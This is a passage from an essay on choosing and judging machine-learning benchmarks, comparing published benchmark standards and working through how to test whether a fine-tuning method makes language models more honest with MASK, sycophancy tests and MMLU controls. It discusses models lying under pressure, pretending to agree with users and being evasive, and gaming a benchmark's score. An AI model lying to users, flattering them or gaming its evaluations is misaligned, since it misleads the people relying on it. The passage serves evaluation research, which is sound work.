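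Few machine learning benchmarks have an organisation like this behind them. Before adopting one, researchers should check for a named contact, a public list of corrections, and code that somebody has run in the past year. They should also work out the easiest change that would raise a model's score. If users wouldn't want that change, the benchmark needs a rule against it or a second measure that would expose it.

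### Where the published standards disagree

BetterBench is the most detailed of the three published standards for AI benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria. They then scored 24 benchmarks 0, 5, 10 or 15 on each criterion and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and reproducible results. Seventeen of the 24 had no ready script for reproducing their published scores.

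MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers were reporting results on both side by side without mentioning this difference.

A high BetterBench score doesn't mean that a benchmark measures what it claims to. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out because judging it takes experts in each subject. BetterBench also weights all its criteria equally, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues put construct validity at the centre of their checklist, but they don't give benchmarks an overall score. The two lists are best used together, Bean's to judge whether a score means what you want it to mean and BetterBench to judge whether other people will be able to use the test.

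The standards also give conflicting advice on several points:

- **Experts.** BetterBench gives credit for involving them. Bowman and Dahl don't want experts to write whole language tests, because they tend to choose the phenomena they study. They prefer ordinary speakers, with experts filling the gaps. That makes sense for everyday English but not for medicine.
- **Size.** Bowman and Dahl want tests that are much larger, much harder or both. Bean and colleagues say that a small, well-chosen set can be more valid than a large one. Both are right, since more questions reduce sampling error but don't make an unrepresentative set representative.
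- **Secrecy.** BetterBench gives credit for making the test data accessible, while Bean and colleagues want some of it held back. A benchmark can do both by publishing one part.
- **Social bias.** Bowman and Dahl want tests for harmful bias attached to every general language benchmark. The two later checklists don't require this.

Both of the later checklists also ask developers to report how uncertain their scores are, which costs very little.

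### A worked choice: does a training method make a model more honest?

Suppose a small group has a new fine-tuning method meant to make language models more honest. The group needs to test whether a model trained this way contradicts its own beliefs less often when it has a reason to contradict them.

A method that merely taught a model more facts would raise its score on TruthfulQA, the obvious first choice. Even perfect documentation wouldn't solve this problem for TruthfulQA, which is one of the benchmarks Reuel and colleagues assessed.

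Another option is a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model repeats the answer its user prefers. It has the advantage of not rewarding general ability, but it covers only one kind of pressure, and a model that had learned to contradict everybody would score well. Its scores also don't distinguish a model that pretends to agree from one that the user has persuaded.

MASK fits the claim much better because it compares what a model says under pressure with what the same model says without it. The group could set up the comparison like this:

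1. Take one downloadable chat model and make two versions. Train one with the new method and the other on the same amount of ordinary data, so that extra training can't explain the difference. Repeat this with five random seeds, because two training runs of the same method can turn out differently.
2. Also test the ordinary version with an instruction to be honest. An instruction like this raised one small model's MASK score by 12 points, so a training method that achieves less is hard to justify.
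3. Count lies only on examples where both versions have a consistent belief, and report evasive answers separately. Otherwise, a method that confused the model or made it evasive would look like a success.
4. Run both versions on MMLU as a control for general ability. If exactly one version is right on 10% of the questions, detecting a 1-point change takes about 7,840 questions, and MMLU has 14,042. If ability has changed, compare versions saved at other points in training until the MMLU scores match.
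5. Ask both versions for 200 pieces of persuasive writing that need no false claims. A model that refuses to write publicity never lies in it, but it isn't much use either.

MASK's answers are public, but this matters less here than on a leaderboard because both versions start from the same model. The group still has to keep MASK's examples, and close imitations of them, out of its own training data and develop the method on other material.

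Whether MASK is large enough depends partly on how accurate its automatic scoring is. Suppose the new method cuts the rate of lying by 5 percentage points, and on 20% of the examples one version of the model lies and the other doesn't. By the formula for paired tests, 620 usable examples are needed. But the automatic scoring matched human labels only about 86% of the time. If it gets a random 14% of its verdicts wrong, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to a measured difference of 3.6, and the number of examples needed rises to about 2,080.

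The group can recover most of this by having people read the examples where the two versions got different verdicts, without knowing which version wrote which answer. The readers would correct false differences but miss some real ones where the scoring gave both versions the same verdict. The group would then need about 820 examples, and people would have to read around 280 of them. MASK has 1,000 public examples, and if both versions have a consistent belief on 80% of them, 800 are usable. The group can therefore reliably detect a difference of about 5 points or more between one pair of models. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take thousands of examples even with perfect scoring.

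The group should write down in advance what would count as success, for example an average drop of at least 5 points in lying, an improvement in all five pairs, and no more than a 1-point change on MMLU. If the method did nothing, all five pairs would still show an improvement by chance about 3% of the time.

Such a result would support the claim that the method reduces lying in this model under the kinds of pressure MASK uses. To claim that the method makes language models more honest in general, the group would have to repeat the comparison on models from other families and test for lies that models tell without pressure.
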